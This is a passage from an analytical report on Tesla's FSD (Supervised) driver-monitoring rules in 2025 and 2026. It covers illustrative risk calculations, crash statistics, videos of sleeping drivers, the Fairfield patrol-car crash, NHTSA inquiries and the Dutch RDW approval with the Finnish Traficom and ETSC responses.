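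The counter may also affect the decision to take over. A driver who brakes early at a railroad crossing, because the car might not stop, ends the streak even if the car was about to brake. This gives drivers a small incentive to wait another second. Most people would presumably give up a streak to avoid a crash, but a driver who takes over early can't know whether there would have been one. No published study has tested whether the counter changes what drivers do. Tesla could reduce the problem by preserving the streak only when it later judged a takeover unnecessary for safety, or by showing drivers the errors they had caught.

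### The owner's manual in 2025 and 2026

Tesla's manual changed over the same period. In April 2025, Tesla told Model S drivers to keep their hands on the wheel in an English edition on its Chinese website. The US edition of May 2026 no longer included that instruction.

| | April 2025, Chinese website | May 2026, US edition |
|---|---|---|
| Hands | On the wheel at all times | No such instruction; be ready to take over at all times |
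| Kind of feature | "Hands-on" | Phrase removed |
| Ignoring these reminders ends FSD | To keep hands on the wheel | To pay attention |
| Handheld devices | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Message if the camera detects one | Pay attention and keep hands on the wheel | Pay attention |
| Strikeouts before a one-week suspension | Five | Five |
| Time to clear a strikeout | 7 days | 3.5 days |

The two editions come from websites for different markets, so some of these differences might reflect the country rather than the date. The two most important ones probably reflect the date, because the US release notes for version 12.4 also included the instruction to keep hands on the wheel and the rule that a strikeout is forgiven after seven days. Both rules have therefore changed in the United States since 2024.

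Dropping the instruction about hands made the manual match what the car had allowed since version 12.4. Halving the time to clear a strikeout, however, did loosen the rules. A driver can now ignore the warnings until they result in a strikeout every four days, or about 91 times a year, without a suspension, twice as often as before.

Drivers have received conflicting signals about whether they can text. Nearly six months after Musk replied that texting was allowed under certain conditions, the manual still prohibited handheld devices and stated that the car would display a message if the camera detected one. Three days after the date of that edition of the manual, Teslarati posted its video of a driver using a phone for 80 seconds without any message from the car.

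### Tesla's case for fewer reminders

Musk has made Tesla's case for fewer reminders in separate remarks over several years. In 2023, according to Teslarati, he gave the main principle: Tesla would reduce the steering-wheel prompts gradually, "proportionate to improved safety". His promise in November 2025 that Tesla would check the safety statistics before allowing drivers to text follows the same principle.

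The principle is reasonable. A reminder is useful because the driver might otherwise miss an error by the car. If the car makes a tenth as many errors, a reminder is a tenth as likely to prevent a crash, but it is just as annoying and still draws the driver's eyes to the screen. At some point reminders would do more harm than good. The month-long trial with the Model 3 supports part of this, since most reminders in the first week went to people who already had a hand on the wheel.

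Musk also argued that strict rules lead drivers to turn FSD off. Tesla Oracle's *FSD v14* (2025) reports that he told shareholders that people turn it off, text, and turn it on again, which he called "less safe". While they text, the car has neither a working autopilot nor an attentive driver. In May of that year, Singh had made the same argument about drivers who switch FSD off to type in a destination. Singh says Musk made it on the April earnings call, but in Rev's transcript Musk complains that strict monitoring makes the subscription less valuable.

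Musk strengthened the argument on that call by adding that people already text, eat lunch, shave and put on makeup at 80 mph in cars that can't drive themselves. If so, it is unfair to compare an FSD driver on the phone with a careful driver who is watching the road. Many of these people would be on the phone anyway, and the question is whether the car should be steering while they are.

Tesla also has a commercial reason to want fewer reminders. In January 2026 Musk wrote that the $99 monthly price would rise as FSD improved, and that the "massive value jump" would come when people could be on their phones or asleep for the whole ride (quoted in InsideHook's *Tesla Is Effectively Ending its Autopilot Feature* (2026)). He was describing unsupervised FSD, but each step towards it also makes the supervised version more attractive. The safety argument may still be right, but Tesla would be tempted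 to loosen the rules even if the safety figures didn't support it.

Both arguments have gaps. The value of a reminder may fall more slowly than the error rate because of the automation paradox. Tesla has not published how often drivers switch FSD off to use a phone. It could also discourage this in other ways, such as having the cabin camera warn drivers who pick up a phone while driving manually, so that they gain less by switching FSD off.

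### A break-even example

The following numbers are invented to illustrate what the switch-off argument depends on. Suppose a mile driven by hand has a relative risk of 1 with the driver fully attentive and 4 with the driver on the phone, while a mile of FSD has a risk of 0.5 with the driver watching and 1.5 with the driver on the phone.

A driver covers 1,000 miles and uses the phone for 5% of them, or 50 miles. The driver switches FSD off for those 50 miles under strict rules but leaves it on under loose rules.

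| | Risk per mile | Strict rules | Loose rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSD, driver watching | 0.5 | 950 miles: 475 | 950 miles: 475 |
| FSD, driver on the phone | 1.5 | none | 50 miles: 75 |
| By hand, driver on the phone | 4 | 50 miles: 200 | none |
| Total risk | | 675 | 550 |

The loose rules are better by 125 points, or nearly a fifth. Musk's argument is therefore sound if drivers use their phones the same amount under both sets of rules.

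But people will probably use their phones more if the car lets them. If phone use under loose rules reaches 17.5%, the total is 825 × 0.5 + 175 × 1.5 = 675, and the advantage is gone. More generally, loose rules are safer as long as:

*growth in phone use < (risk by hand with phone − risk of FSD watched) ÷ (risk of FSD with phone − risk of FSD watched)*

With these weights the right-hand side is 3.5, so phone use may grow up to three and a half times. The month-long Volvo trial suggests that growth of this size is plausible, since two of its three groups more than tripled the share of time they spent on other activities with the system on. The comparison is rough, because that increase came with experience rather than a change of rules.

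The example also assumes that strict rules never persuade anyone to put the phone away. If drivers use the phone while driving manually for only some of the 50 miles, and watch the road with FSD on for the rest, the strict total falls. It drops below 550 if less than about 29% of their intended phone use happens while driving manually. Whether strict rules are better could therefore depend on how many drivers switch FSD off because the reminders annoy them and how many put the phone away.

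Loose rules might also make drivers less watchful even during the 950 miles when they are off the phone. There are so many of these miles that a small increase in risk per mile matters. If that risk rises from 0.5 to just over 0.63, the total under loose rules reaches 675 again, even with phone use at 5%.

The result depends just as much on how risky FSD is while the driver is using a phone. If that risk is 3 instead of 1.5, phone use can only grow from 5% to 7% before the loose rules are worse. If it is 0.6, because the software hardly needs supervision, drivers could use the phone for all 1,000 miles and the total would be 600, still less than 675. Tesla's argument will be correct at some level of reliability, and the dispute is about whether version 14 had reached it.

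Better numbers would require the following data:

- collisions per mile with FSD on, separately for drivers who were watching the road and drivers on a phone, on similar roads
- the same for driving by hand
- the share of all miles, with FSD on or off, in which drivers used a phone before and after each loosening
- how often drivers switch FSD off, pick up a phone and switch it on again
- how attentive drivers are under each set of rules when they aren't using a phone

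Tesla's cars have the sensors to collect much of this, although owners decide whether to share cabin images. Tesla could also run a more direct test by giving looser limits to a random half of the cars getting an update and comparing collisions over all their miles, including those driven by hand. Serious collisions are rare, so the test would have to be large. At one collision per 6 million miles, it would need about 2.6 billion miles from each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% increase. Tesla is one of the few companies whose customers drive enough for such a test to be feasible.

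### What miles per collision can show about supervision

Tesla does publish crash statistics, on a page launched in November 2025, and the figures look very good. In February 2026 Tesla counted 830 major collisions over roughly 4.4 billion miles driven with FSD on in the United States and Canada, or one every 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* gives the October figures, which cover 12 months.

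| | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD on | 6,006,200 |
| Tesla driven by hand, active safety features on | 2,031,221 |
| Average US driver | 660,164 |

Tesla advertises the ratio to the average driver, which is about nine. The ratio to other Teslas, about three, is the fairer comparison because those cars are similar in age and safety equipment. Koopman notes in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the US average represents cars more than 12 years old. He dismissed the November report as "marketing puffery" and argued that its claims don't stand up to scrutiny. Electrek also reports that experts have long criticized Tesla's method.

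The figures measure the car and the driver together, so even if they were beyond dispute, they would not show that drivers can safely pay less attention. Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025) quotes Tesla's statement that a collision becomes less likely with FSD engaged "and under your active supervision".

Very different cars could produce the same result. Suppose for simplicity that every dangerous error the driver misses ends in a major collision. Each of these three cars would then have one collision per 6 million miles:

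| Dangerous error every | Share the driver catches | Miles per collision if the driver catches five points fewer | Miles per collision with no supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 miles | 99% | 1 million | 60,000 |
| 600,000 miles | 90% | 4 million | 600,000 |
| 3 million miles | 50% | 5.5 million | 3 million |

The published figure is consistent with FSD being like either the first car or the third. If it is like the third, Tesla can relax the reminders with little harm, and an inattentive driver would still have fewer collisions than someone driving a Tesla by hand. If it is like the first, drivers who become slightly less watchful will have six times as many collisions.

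Telling these cars apart would require Tesla to publish how often drivers prevent a collision. Its driverless robotaxis in Texas could also provide evidence, because nobody sits in them to catch errors, but Teslarati acknowledged that the fleet was still small in mid-2026. Musk evidently thought supervision still mattered. In January 2026 he wrote that safe unsupervised driving would need roughly 10 billion miles of training data, and Tesla then had a little over 7 billion.

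Tesla counts a collision against FSD only if the system was on within the five seconds before it. If a driver switches FSD off to text and crashes 20 seconds later, the collision is counted under manual driving. Strict reminders can therefore make FSD look safer by shifting phone use to manual driving. In the break-even example, FSD's risk per mile rises from 0.5 under strict rules to 0.55 under loose ones, so its record gets worse even though the driver's total risk falls. If Musk is right that many drivers switch FSD off to text, some of the threefold gap between FSD and manually driven Teslas comes from this shift.

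The figure improved from 5.3 million miles in February to 6.0 million in October, while the reminders became rarer. This is some evidence that looser monitoring has not led to a large increase in collisions. But the software improved at the same time, which may have hidden a smaller increase. The October figure also covers a whole year, and customers had version 14.3.3 for at most the last third of it.

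## Sleeping and distracted drivers and the response in the United States, 2026

Tesla's crash statistics don't separate attentive drivers from inattentive ones, so they can't show how often people stop supervising. In 2026, most of the public evidence about lapses in supervision came from videos, traffic stops and a crash in California.

### The NBC videos

NBC News identified 43 online videos that appear to show someone asleep in the driver's seat of a moving Tesla, 17 of them from 2026. The Office of Raja Krishnamoorthi's *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026) summarises the investigation, which also covered videos of drivers using laptops or watching videos while FSD was on. Some drivers told NBC that they had defeated the cabin camera's monitoring. *43 водителя Tesla засняли спящими за рулём с включенным автопилотом* (Darth Sahara,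 2026) reports that NBC also found 13 cases in which drivers were fined for using the system dangerously.

Posted videos are a reasonable way to find out whether something happens at all, but they vary in quality as evidence. A passing motorist usually can't tell which system is on, if any. Carscoops describes a clip of a woman nodding off in a Model X on a US highway and notes that she could have been using either FSD or Autopilot. Some owners film themselves breaking the rules to get attention online, and a few may only be pretending to sleep.

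A clip of a driver who appears to be asleep is evidence that the safeguard failed only if it runs longer than the warnings should have taken. If the driver appears to be asleep for ten seconds, the car may have been about to sound a warning.

A traffic stop on 2 September is stronger evidence than most clips. California Highway Patrol (CHP) officers saw a Tesla travelling at about 60 mph on Interstate 80 in Solano County, with the driver slumped in his seat in dark sunglasses, and filmed him before stopping the car, according to World Journal's *特斯拉時速60哩狂奔 駕駛竟睡著 警沿路跟拍開罰單*. Estado de Minas' *Tesla* (2026) adds that FSD was driving.

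Three days later, another motorist called the police about a Tesla on Interstate 70 in Colorado whose driver and passenger both seemed to be asleep. State troopers couldn't find the car, so the report is unconfirmed. Fedore (2026), in *Reports Of Tesla Driver Blissfully Asleep While Driving On I-70 In Colorado*, also interviewed Eric Secrist, a Tesla owner in Wyoming who has accidentally dozed off. "It sees you dozing off, and it does wake you up," he said. Nobody is likely to film a driver whom the car has just woken, so a collection of videos will show almost only the monitor's failures.

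### Why the videos give no rate

Together, the videos and the September stop make it very likely that a Tesla will sometimes keep driving with a sleeping person at the wheel, but they don't show how often this happens.

Tesla's safety figures from February 2026 cover roughly 4.4 billion miles with FSD on. Dividing that by the 17 videos from 2026 gives one sleeping driver every 260 million miles. This greatly understates the problem because hardly any sleeping drivers end up in a video. The mileage and the videos also cover different periods. If one sleeping driver in 100 ended up in a video, there would be one every 2.6 million miles. If one in 10,000 did, there would be one every 26,000 miles. Nobody knows the real fraction, so the videos can't establish how common the problem is.

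They also can't show whether the problem is growing. Seventeen of 43 is a large share for part of one year, but Tesla has more cars on the road than it used to, and people may be quicker to film a sleeping driver now that such clips get attention.

Comparing Teslas with other cars is even harder, because people who fall asleep while driving by hand usually drift out of their lane within seconds, so they appear in crash reports rather than minute-long videos. Teslas can therefore dominate the videos even if their drivers fall asleep no more often than other drivers. The videos are also some evidence in Tesla's favour, because the car was keeping a sleeping person in the lane.

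Measuring how often drivers fall asleep would require counting sleep episodes, including those that ended harmlessly, and the miles driven in a random sample of trips. About 100 episodes would be enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 20% either way. If drivers fall asleep once per million miles, finding that many episodes would require checking about 100 million miles, or a little over 2% of the miles in Tesla's February figures.

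A count of drivers would show what share of FSD users fall asleep while using the system. If researchers followed 1,000 randomly chosen users for a year and 30 fell asleep at least once, the share would be 3%, give or take about one percentage point. The study would also show whether many people nod off once or a few do it every week. One driver accounted for most of the lockouts in the Model 3 trial, so a few people may well be responsible for much of the sleeping. Tesla could suspend a small group of drivers, but it would need a better monitor if many drivers had occasional lapses.

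Tesla is in the best position to count drowsy drivers, since its cars already detect drowsiness. It could publish the number of detections per million miles with FSD on and per million miles driven by hand, matched by road type and time of day so that long night drives don't distort the comparison.

Tesla's federal crash reports for July 2026 listed 236 crashes involving its driver-assistance systems, the most in any month, according to an Electrek analysis cited by World Journal. Four were fatal. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported on further deaths and raised the question of how much the public can learn from records the government has redacted. In these reports, "engaged" means only that the system was on around the time of the crash, not that it caused the crash or that the driver was asleep or distracted.

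In June, Senator Edward Markey had written to the head of NHTSA about the same lack of data. He argued that Tesla appeared to have promoted FSD with misleading and incomplete safety statistics, and that this exposed dangerous gaps in the data NHTSA collects (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

### Krishnamoorthi's letter and the drowsiness message

On 9 September 2026 Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, wrote to Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy, whose department includes NHTSA. He cited the NBC videos and asked for answers to five questions by 30 September:

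- Does NHTSA know about the videos, and has it assessed whether they indicate a systemic problem with Tesla's monitoring?
- Has it discussed them with Tesla, and what has Tesla told it about how often drivers behave this way?
- What data does it have on inattention and drowsiness in crashes since January 2024?
- How effective does it think the cabin camera is, including when the camera has a poor view of the driver?
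- What findings would lead it to treat the monitoring as a safety defect?

The second and third questions come closest to asking for a rate. The fifth may be the most useful, because it asks NHTSA to commit to a standard before it has the results. CNA reported that Tesla, the department and NHTSA had no immediate comment. Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos* predicted that little would come of the letter, since a letter from a member of Congress is rarely enough to make a federal agency act.

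Krishnamoorthi also objected to two messages that Tesla reportedly introduced with software update 2025.32.3. They read "Lane drift detected. Let FSD assist so you can stay focused" and "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD." He accepted that it might be fine to suggest driver assistance to an alert driver who drifts briefly. But he argued that a drowsy driver is different, because FSD needs constant supervision and the car has just detected that this driver may be less able to provide it.

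The message has some merit. A drowsy person driving by hand is already dangerous, and the nearest place to stop may be many miles away. The car can hold the lane if the driver nods off for three seconds. But the driver may also take the message as a reason to keep going, and supervising is duller than driving, which makes it harder to stay awake.

An example with invented numbers shows how both can be true. Suppose that a mile driven by hand has a risk of 1 with a rested driver and 4 with a drowsy one, and that a mile of FSD with a drowsy supervisor has a risk of 2. The driver has 60 miles to go, with a rest area after 10.

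| What the driver does | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Drives by hand all the way, drowsy | 240 |
| Uses FSD all the way, drowsy | 120 |
| Drives by hand to the rest area, sleeps, drives on by hand | 90 |
| Uses FSD to the rest area, sleeps, drives on by hand | 70 |

The message halves the risk for someone who would never have stopped, but raises it by a third for someone who would have stopped and is persuaded to carry on. With these numbers, the best advice is to both turn FSD on and go to the rest area, and a car with built-in navigation could offer to drive there. Tesla's message only suggests turning FSD on. Electrek criticized Tesla more harshly, arguing that the car should pull over and require hands on the wheel, and that Tesla had designed the monitoring to keep the feature on rather than to keep the driver awake.

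Krishnamoorthi's objection therefore seems right about the wording, though it doesn't follow that a drowsy driver is safer with FSD off.

### The Fairfield crash

Shortly before midnight on 13 October 2026, California Highway Patrol officers were working at the scene of a crash on Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California. The crash had killed a 19-year-old about an hour earlier, and the officers had closed four lanes with cones and flares. A Tesla drove into the closed lanes at freeway speed and hit the back of a parked patrol car.

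Two officers inside the patrol car were seriously injured and spent the night in hospital. KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates* reports that two others, standing behind the patrol car, ran out of the way in time. The Tesla's driver, a 22-year-old man from Sacramento, had minor injuries according to KQED and none according to Sukheja's *California man crashes into police car after falling asleep*.

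The evidence that he had been asleep in a self-driving Tesla, which many headlines stated as fact, is weaker than the evidence for the collision.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The Tesla passed flares and cones and hit the patrol car from behind | CHP's dashcam video |
| Emergency vehicles at the scene had their lights flashing | CHP's statement |
| The driver was not drunk | CHP's investigators |
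| The driver was asleep | The driver's own account |
| FSD was on | The driver's own account |
| The car warned him before the crash, or didn't | CHP had not disclosed this |
| The model and software version | CHP had not disclosed these |

Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) makes the same distinction and notes that the car's data logs could show what the system was doing. A week after the crash, police had not said whether the driver had responded to any alerts or been fined, according to Infobae's *Un Tesla chocó contra una patrulla en California mientras su conductor dormía* (2026).

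The driver had little to gain by admitting that he was asleep, so that part of his account is fairly believable. His claim that FSD was on needs more confirmation, because it might shift some of the blame to Tesla. He could also be wrong about this, for instance if he had cancelled the system without noticing, as some Autopilot drivers did in the crashes that NHTSA reviewed.

If he was right on both points, the car didn't respond properly to a closed road, and the monitor didn't get him to take over in time. How badly the monitor failed depends on how long he had been asleep. In the Model 3 trial, Autopilot's reminders took up to about 25 seconds to reach the louder warnings, and a car at 65 mph travels about 730 metres in that time. If FSD's warnings are similarly slow and he dozed off 20 seconds before the cones, the monitor might have been working as Tesla designed it. If he had been asleep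 for ten minutes, it failed completely. If someone publishes the logs, they should show which of these happened.

If FSD was off, the crash says nothing about supervision, because he was then an ordinary driver who fell asleep.

In a similar crash in Fullerton, California, in June 2024, a driver hit a police car parked at the scene of a fatal crash. He said he had been on his phone with "self-drive" mode on, but Digital Trends notes that the police never confirmed which system was active, or whether any was. The two crashes resemble the emergency-vehicle collisions that led to the 2023 recall, but two drivers' accounts aren't enough to conclude that the old problem persists in FSD.

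### When the driver stops responding

A sleeping driver can't respond to a message on the screen. What matters then is what the car does after its last warning.

Tesla's owner's manual has long described the final stage the same way. The car turns the feature off for the rest of the drive and tells the driver to steer. If the driver still doesn't take over, the car sounds a continuous chime, turns on the hazard lights and slows to a stop.

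This is much better than letting go of the steering while the driver is asleep, and it gives the chime some time to wake them. But the car has to detect a problem first, and the sequence never starts if the monitor classifies a slumped driver as attentive. The officers who filmed the driver on 2 September apparently saw a car travelling normally.

Stopping is also risky, because a car halted in an open lane at night becomes an obstacle like the ones the two Ford drivers using BlueCruise hit in 2024. In Fairfield, a car hit the patrol car despite the flares, cones and flashing lights around it. A driver woken by a loud chime may also grab the wheel before understanding where the car is. The shoulder is usually a safer place to stop, but many roads don't have one.

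The driver-monitoring changes in version 15 affect the earlier part of the process. Better monitoring of drivers in sunglasses could help with drivers like the one on Interstate 80, whose dark glasses may have hidden his eyes. But in the release notes, which Teslarati reproduces, Tesla doesn't say whether the looser rules in the faster profiles apply only to glances away from the road or also to closed eyes, which would be hard to justify at any speed.

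### Does the car warn the driver when it sees poorly?

NHTSA's most advanced investigation of FSD concerns another kind of warning. In March 2026 the agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. An engineering analysis is the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or seeks a recall.

Glare, or dust and other things in the air, can make it hard for FSD's cameras to see the road. Tesla has software that is supposed to detect this, which NHTSA calls a "degradation detection" system. The agency wants to know whether the software recognises poor visibility and then warns drivers adequately and early enough for them to respond. NHTSA has identified nine incidents, including one death and one injury.

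This matters for supervision because drivers can't tell what the cameras are detecting. Someone squinting into a low sun knows that visibility is bad, but not whether the car can still detect a lorry ahead. A good warning would prompt the driver to watch more closely, or to take over, before the car makes a mistake. At 65 mph, a warning ten seconds before a hazard gives the driver about 290 metres, while a one-second warning gives only 29 metres and is little better than none.

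Drivers may also come to depend on the warning, as with the alarms in the plants Bainbridge described, and assume that the cameras have a clear view when no warning appears. Making the software more sensitive would help only up to a point, because people learn to ignore a warning that appears too often, such as at every sunset.

Tesla has developed a software fix but estimates that it would have prevented only three of the nine crashes, according to Electrek. An attentive driver might have prevented some of the others, although the glare may have blinded both the driver and the cameras.

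Krishnamoorthi cited EA26002 in his letter, but most of his questions are outside its scope. The analysis concerns the cameras that face the road, and even a perfect visibility warning would be of limited use to a sleeping driver. NHTSA could end the analysis with a recall without determining whether the cabin camera keeps drivers awake.

NHTSA opened another investigation in October 2025, which is still open. According to CNA, it covers 2.9 million Teslas and followed a series of crashes and more than 50 reports of traffic violations by FSD. In each violation, the driver also didn't stop the car in time, either because they were inattentive or because they were attentive but expected the car to brake.

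### Texting and the driver's legal position

NHTSA also asked Tesla to explain Musk's December 2025 post saying that FSD users could text depending on the traffic. If the software does allow more phone use in light traffic, it permits something the owner's manual forbids. If it doesn't, Musk gave drivers a false impression of what the car would let them do, and some may have acted on it.

Musk's posts do not change the law for drivers. After the Fairfield crash, CHP called FSD a Level 2 system that requires continuous supervision and told drivers, "YOU are responsible for your vehicle's actions!" (quoted in Mint's *Tesla driver allegedly asleep with Full Self-Driving on?* (2026)). Drivers who text or sleep while FSD is on therefore cannot defend themselves by saying that the car allowed it.

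CHP officer Scott Heitman said after the 2 September stop that California has no specific penalty for sleeping while using driver assistance, so his colleagues cited the driver for unsafe speed. He reasoned that the only safe speed for a sleeping driver is zero. In Colorado, a state trooper told Fedore that it is illegal to be asleep at the wheel.

Tesla can be responsible even when the driver is too, as the Florida jury decided in the Autopilot case. NHTSA also considers whether a manufacturer could have foreseen the misuse. After 43 videos and a letter from a congressman, Tesla would find it hard to argue that it could not foresee drivers falling asleep.

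## The stricter European version, 2026

US carmakers certify their own cars, so NHTSA usually examines a driver-assistance system only after it is on the road. In the European Union, an authority has to approve the system first. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved FSD (Supervised) on 10 April 2026 after more than a year and a half of testing. Dutch owners with Tesla's newer computer, HW4, could then drive with their hands off the wheel as long as they watched the road.

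RDW stressed that the US and European versions run different software and are not comparable. Driver monitoring already differed between the two markets in December 2023, when Tesla recalled two million US cars and RDW planned no recall in Europe. Malay Mail's *Dutch vehicle authority RDW says no Tesla recall planned in Europe* (2023) reports that the agency gave monitoring and warnings as examples of what was different in Europe.

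### Regulation 171 and the exemption

The European standard for systems like Tesla's is UN Regulation 171 (R171). It requires manufacturers to take measures against overreliance, including a mix of visual, audible and haptic (felt) warnings, according to Electrek. Manufacturers must also report safety-critical incidents and send the authority a performance report at least once a year. The Dutch approval contains more than 400 individual requirements, according to The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla's FSD Supervised* (2026).

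Traficom (2026), Finland's transport agency, describes where Tesla's system went beyond the existing rules. Those rules already let a car steer itself on ordinary roads if the driver's hands stay on the wheel, and they allow hands-free systems on motorways. FSD let drivers take their hands off the wheel in cities and on country roads too, and it could adapt its speed to other traffic when the speed limit it had detected was uncertain or wrong. Tesla also needed some smaller exemptions because the rules were written for separate functions working in parallel, while FSD operates as a single system.

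Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval regulation allows such exemptions for new technology if the applicant demonstrates at least the level of safety that current requirements provide. For driver monitoring, this raises the same trade-off between monitoring the driver's eyes and checking for hands on the wheel as version 12.4 did in the United States.

Tesla was not the first company to use this route. Ford's BlueCruise has an Article 39 approval too, but only for motorways.

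### What RDW says the car checks

According to RDW, the car's sensors check that the driver is watching the road and that their hands are free to grab the wheel. If the driver seems inattentive, the car gives signals, and the driver has to show that they are paying attention. Drivers who repeatedly fail to do so cannot use the system for a while. RDW says this makes it impossible to read a newspaper while driving.

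In Autoblog's *Moet je niet juist meer opletten met Tesla FSD aan?*, Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, who manages type approvals at RDW, said that looking the wrong way or holding a phone soon brings a warning, and that drivers who ignore warnings can lose access for up to a week. He compared the monitor to a speed camera inside the car. He also said that the system checks whether the driver is engaged in driving, but a camera can't establish that, since most of the Volvo drivers who hit the obstacle were looking at it.

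RDW has more control over software updates than NHTSA does. Manufacturers normally decide whether an update affects an approval, but in this case RDW wants to assess updates beforehand and decide whether they need more tests. Tesla therefore couldn't easily repeat in Europe what it did in the United States with version 13.2.9, when it loosened the camera check without telling anyone.

### The evidence for the approval

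RDW described its evidence in *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, which it published after questions in the Dutch parliament in June 2026. It did more than 1,000 test runs of its own and spent over 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads, including busy cities and extreme weather. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with the system in Europe. The agency compared these test cars with recent Teslas that lacked FSD but met European rules, and its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis.

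The 1.8 million kilometres of testing is too little to compare serious crash rates directly. By Tesla's US figures, a Tesla driven by hand has a major collision about every 3.3 million kilometres. If European rates are similar, the comparison cars would have had less than one such collision, on average, over the test distance. RDW therefore presumably relied on other measures, such as how the car behaved in set situations. Test drivers may also supervise better than ordinary owners, because their job is to look for errors.

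After the approval, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas covered about 24 million kilometres "without any relevant incidents". RDW didn't define "relevant", which might exclude, for example, collisions that another motorist caused. At the US rate for manually driven Teslas, one would expect about seven major collisions over that distance, so having none would be impressive.

The distance also averages only about 600 kilometres per car. In the month-long Volvo trial, two of the three groups were careful at first and became much more distracted in the second half. Many Dutch owners were probably still in that careful period in June.

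RDW has not published its test criteria, its results or the comparison with other Teslas. It says that manufacturers give it commercially sensitive information and that it can disclose only what type-approval law allows. These limits are real, but outsiders still have to take the agency's conclusion on trust.

In April, RDW wrote that strict monitoring made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems", but by June it said only that the system was "at least as safe". The later wording is closer to what Article 39 requires, and RDW gave no reason for the change. Neither version compares FSD with driving by hand. Cicchino found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, so a system that is as safe as other assistance systems may not be much safer than an ordinary car with automatic emergency braking.

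Reuters reported in June that Tesla had overstated safety data in its application. RDW denied that the data were misleading and pointed to its independent tests, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*.

Tesla later published a central part of the material behind the Dutch approval. ecomento's *Tesla veröffentlicht FSD-Sicherheitsdaten für Europa* (2026) summarises the company's figures for more than three billion kilometres in 2025. Compared with manual driving, Tesla reported the following reductions in serious crashes:

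| Type of road | Fewer serious crashes with FSD |
|---|---|
| Motorways | 45% |
| Main roads | 69% |
| City streets | 50% |
| Minor roads | 40% |

Splitting the figures by road type improves on Tesla's usual safety statistics because it removes much of the distortion from motorways being safer. However, European customers couldn't use FSD in 2025, so nearly all of that distance must come from other markets. RDW's warning that the US and European versions are not comparable applies here too. Tesla also reported 67% fewer events due to driver fatigue on motorways. The car may have kept drowsy drivers in their lane, so the figure doesn't show that they were more awake.

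For Europe, Tesla reported that a crash was 4.1 times less likely with FSD than in manual driving, over 100 million kilometres. If Tesla counted only major collisions and the US rate for manual driving applied, there would have been seven or eight collisions with FSD on, compared with about 31 over the same distance driven manually. With so few collisions, the true ratio could be from about two to ten. If the comparison is fair, this is decent evidence that the car and an attentive European driver do well together, but it doesn't separate the driver's contribution from the car's.

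### The European Transport Safety Council's questions

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a non-profit road-safety group, wrote to RDW six days after the approval. In *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), it asked for evidence on nine points, several of them about supervision:

- How does the car judge that a driver's hands are available, and does it require one hand or both?
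- How reliably does it detect a phone or another object in the driver's hand, and what does it do then?
- By how much does driving hands-free lengthen a driver's reaction time?
- How did RDW assess overreliance and foreseeable misuse over days, weeks and months?

A held object can delay a takeover even when the driver is watching the road. Someone with a coffee in one hand and the other hand on their lap has to put the cup down or steer with one hand. Van Nieuwenhoven's remark that a phone brings a quick warning is some evidence that the system detects phones, but it gives no detection rate and doesn't cover other objects. In the fatal BlueCruise crash in Philadelphia, the driver was probably looking at her phone, and Ford's monitor didn't detect it.

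Reaction time is easier to study. In the MIT trial of Super Cruise, drivers took 0.6 seconds longer to resume steering if their hands were off the wheel. A car at 100 km/h travels about 17 metres in that time. RDW could measure the same delay with drivers in a Tesla, ideally when the car makes an error without warning them.

How drivers behave after months of use is the hardest question to answer before an approval, because ordinary owners must first use the system for that long. ETSC cited the NTSB's finding that overreliance contributed to two fatal crashes in the United States. RDW has since made Tesla report monthly instead of yearly. If those reports include reminders and suspensions per kilometre for the same drivers over time, they could show whether people start testing the monitor's limits as they gain experience.

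ETSC also disputed RDW's claim that correct use of the system contributes positively to road safety. Its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised*, sent to transport ministers in June, argues that no public evidence supports this claim. The letter relies on the same IIHS research, which covered much simpler systems than FSD. But Article 39 puts the burden of proof on the applicant, so ETSC's request for the data is reasonable.

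Most errors people have noticed on European streets are mundane. Autoblog mentions videos in which a Tesla enters a cycle path or a dead-end road. Van Nieuwenhoven responded that a driver can intervene when the car turns onto a cycle path. In Belgian tests, the system ignored 30 km/h signs and often tried to overtake cyclists, according to Motori Magazine's *UE blocca l'autorizzazione al Full Self-Driving di Tesla* (2026). Frequent minor errors may keep drivers alert for now, as they seem to have done for the FSD Beta users Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed.

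### Traficom's analysis of the takeover

Traficom published the most detailed public assessment of the driver's role on 23 June 2026. Jukka Juhola, a senior specialist at the agency, called monitoring and intervention by the driver the system's "primary means of risk management". If so, the cabin camera is part of the car's main protection against its own errors, and failing to detect an inattentive driver matters more than it would in a car that could handle most failures by itself.

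Juhola pointed out that hands-free driving adds a step to taking back the steering, because the driver must first move their hands to the wheel. The wheel may be turning, and the driver has to grab it while watching the traffic. Some Teslas have an unusually shaped steering wheel that could be harder to grip. Traficom was particularly interested in sudden errors at higher speeds and in slippery conditions, when the driver has little time to correct the car.

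Traficom also noted that FSD reacts faster than a person in some situations, so a driver who waits to see what it does may act too late. The agency concluded that drivers must be able to anticipate when the system will go wrong. That is a demanding requirement, given that Tesla's US manual warns drivers never to predict where the car will stop or continue at an intersection.

Finnish highways often have two-way traffic, bends and hills, with speed limits of 60 to 100 km/h. The system can overtake on such roads, although Tesla's manual warns that it doesn't work optimally on roads with sharp curves. While the car is overtaking, the driver, whose hands may be off the wheel, has to judge whether it has detected oncoming traffic and whether there is still time to pull back.

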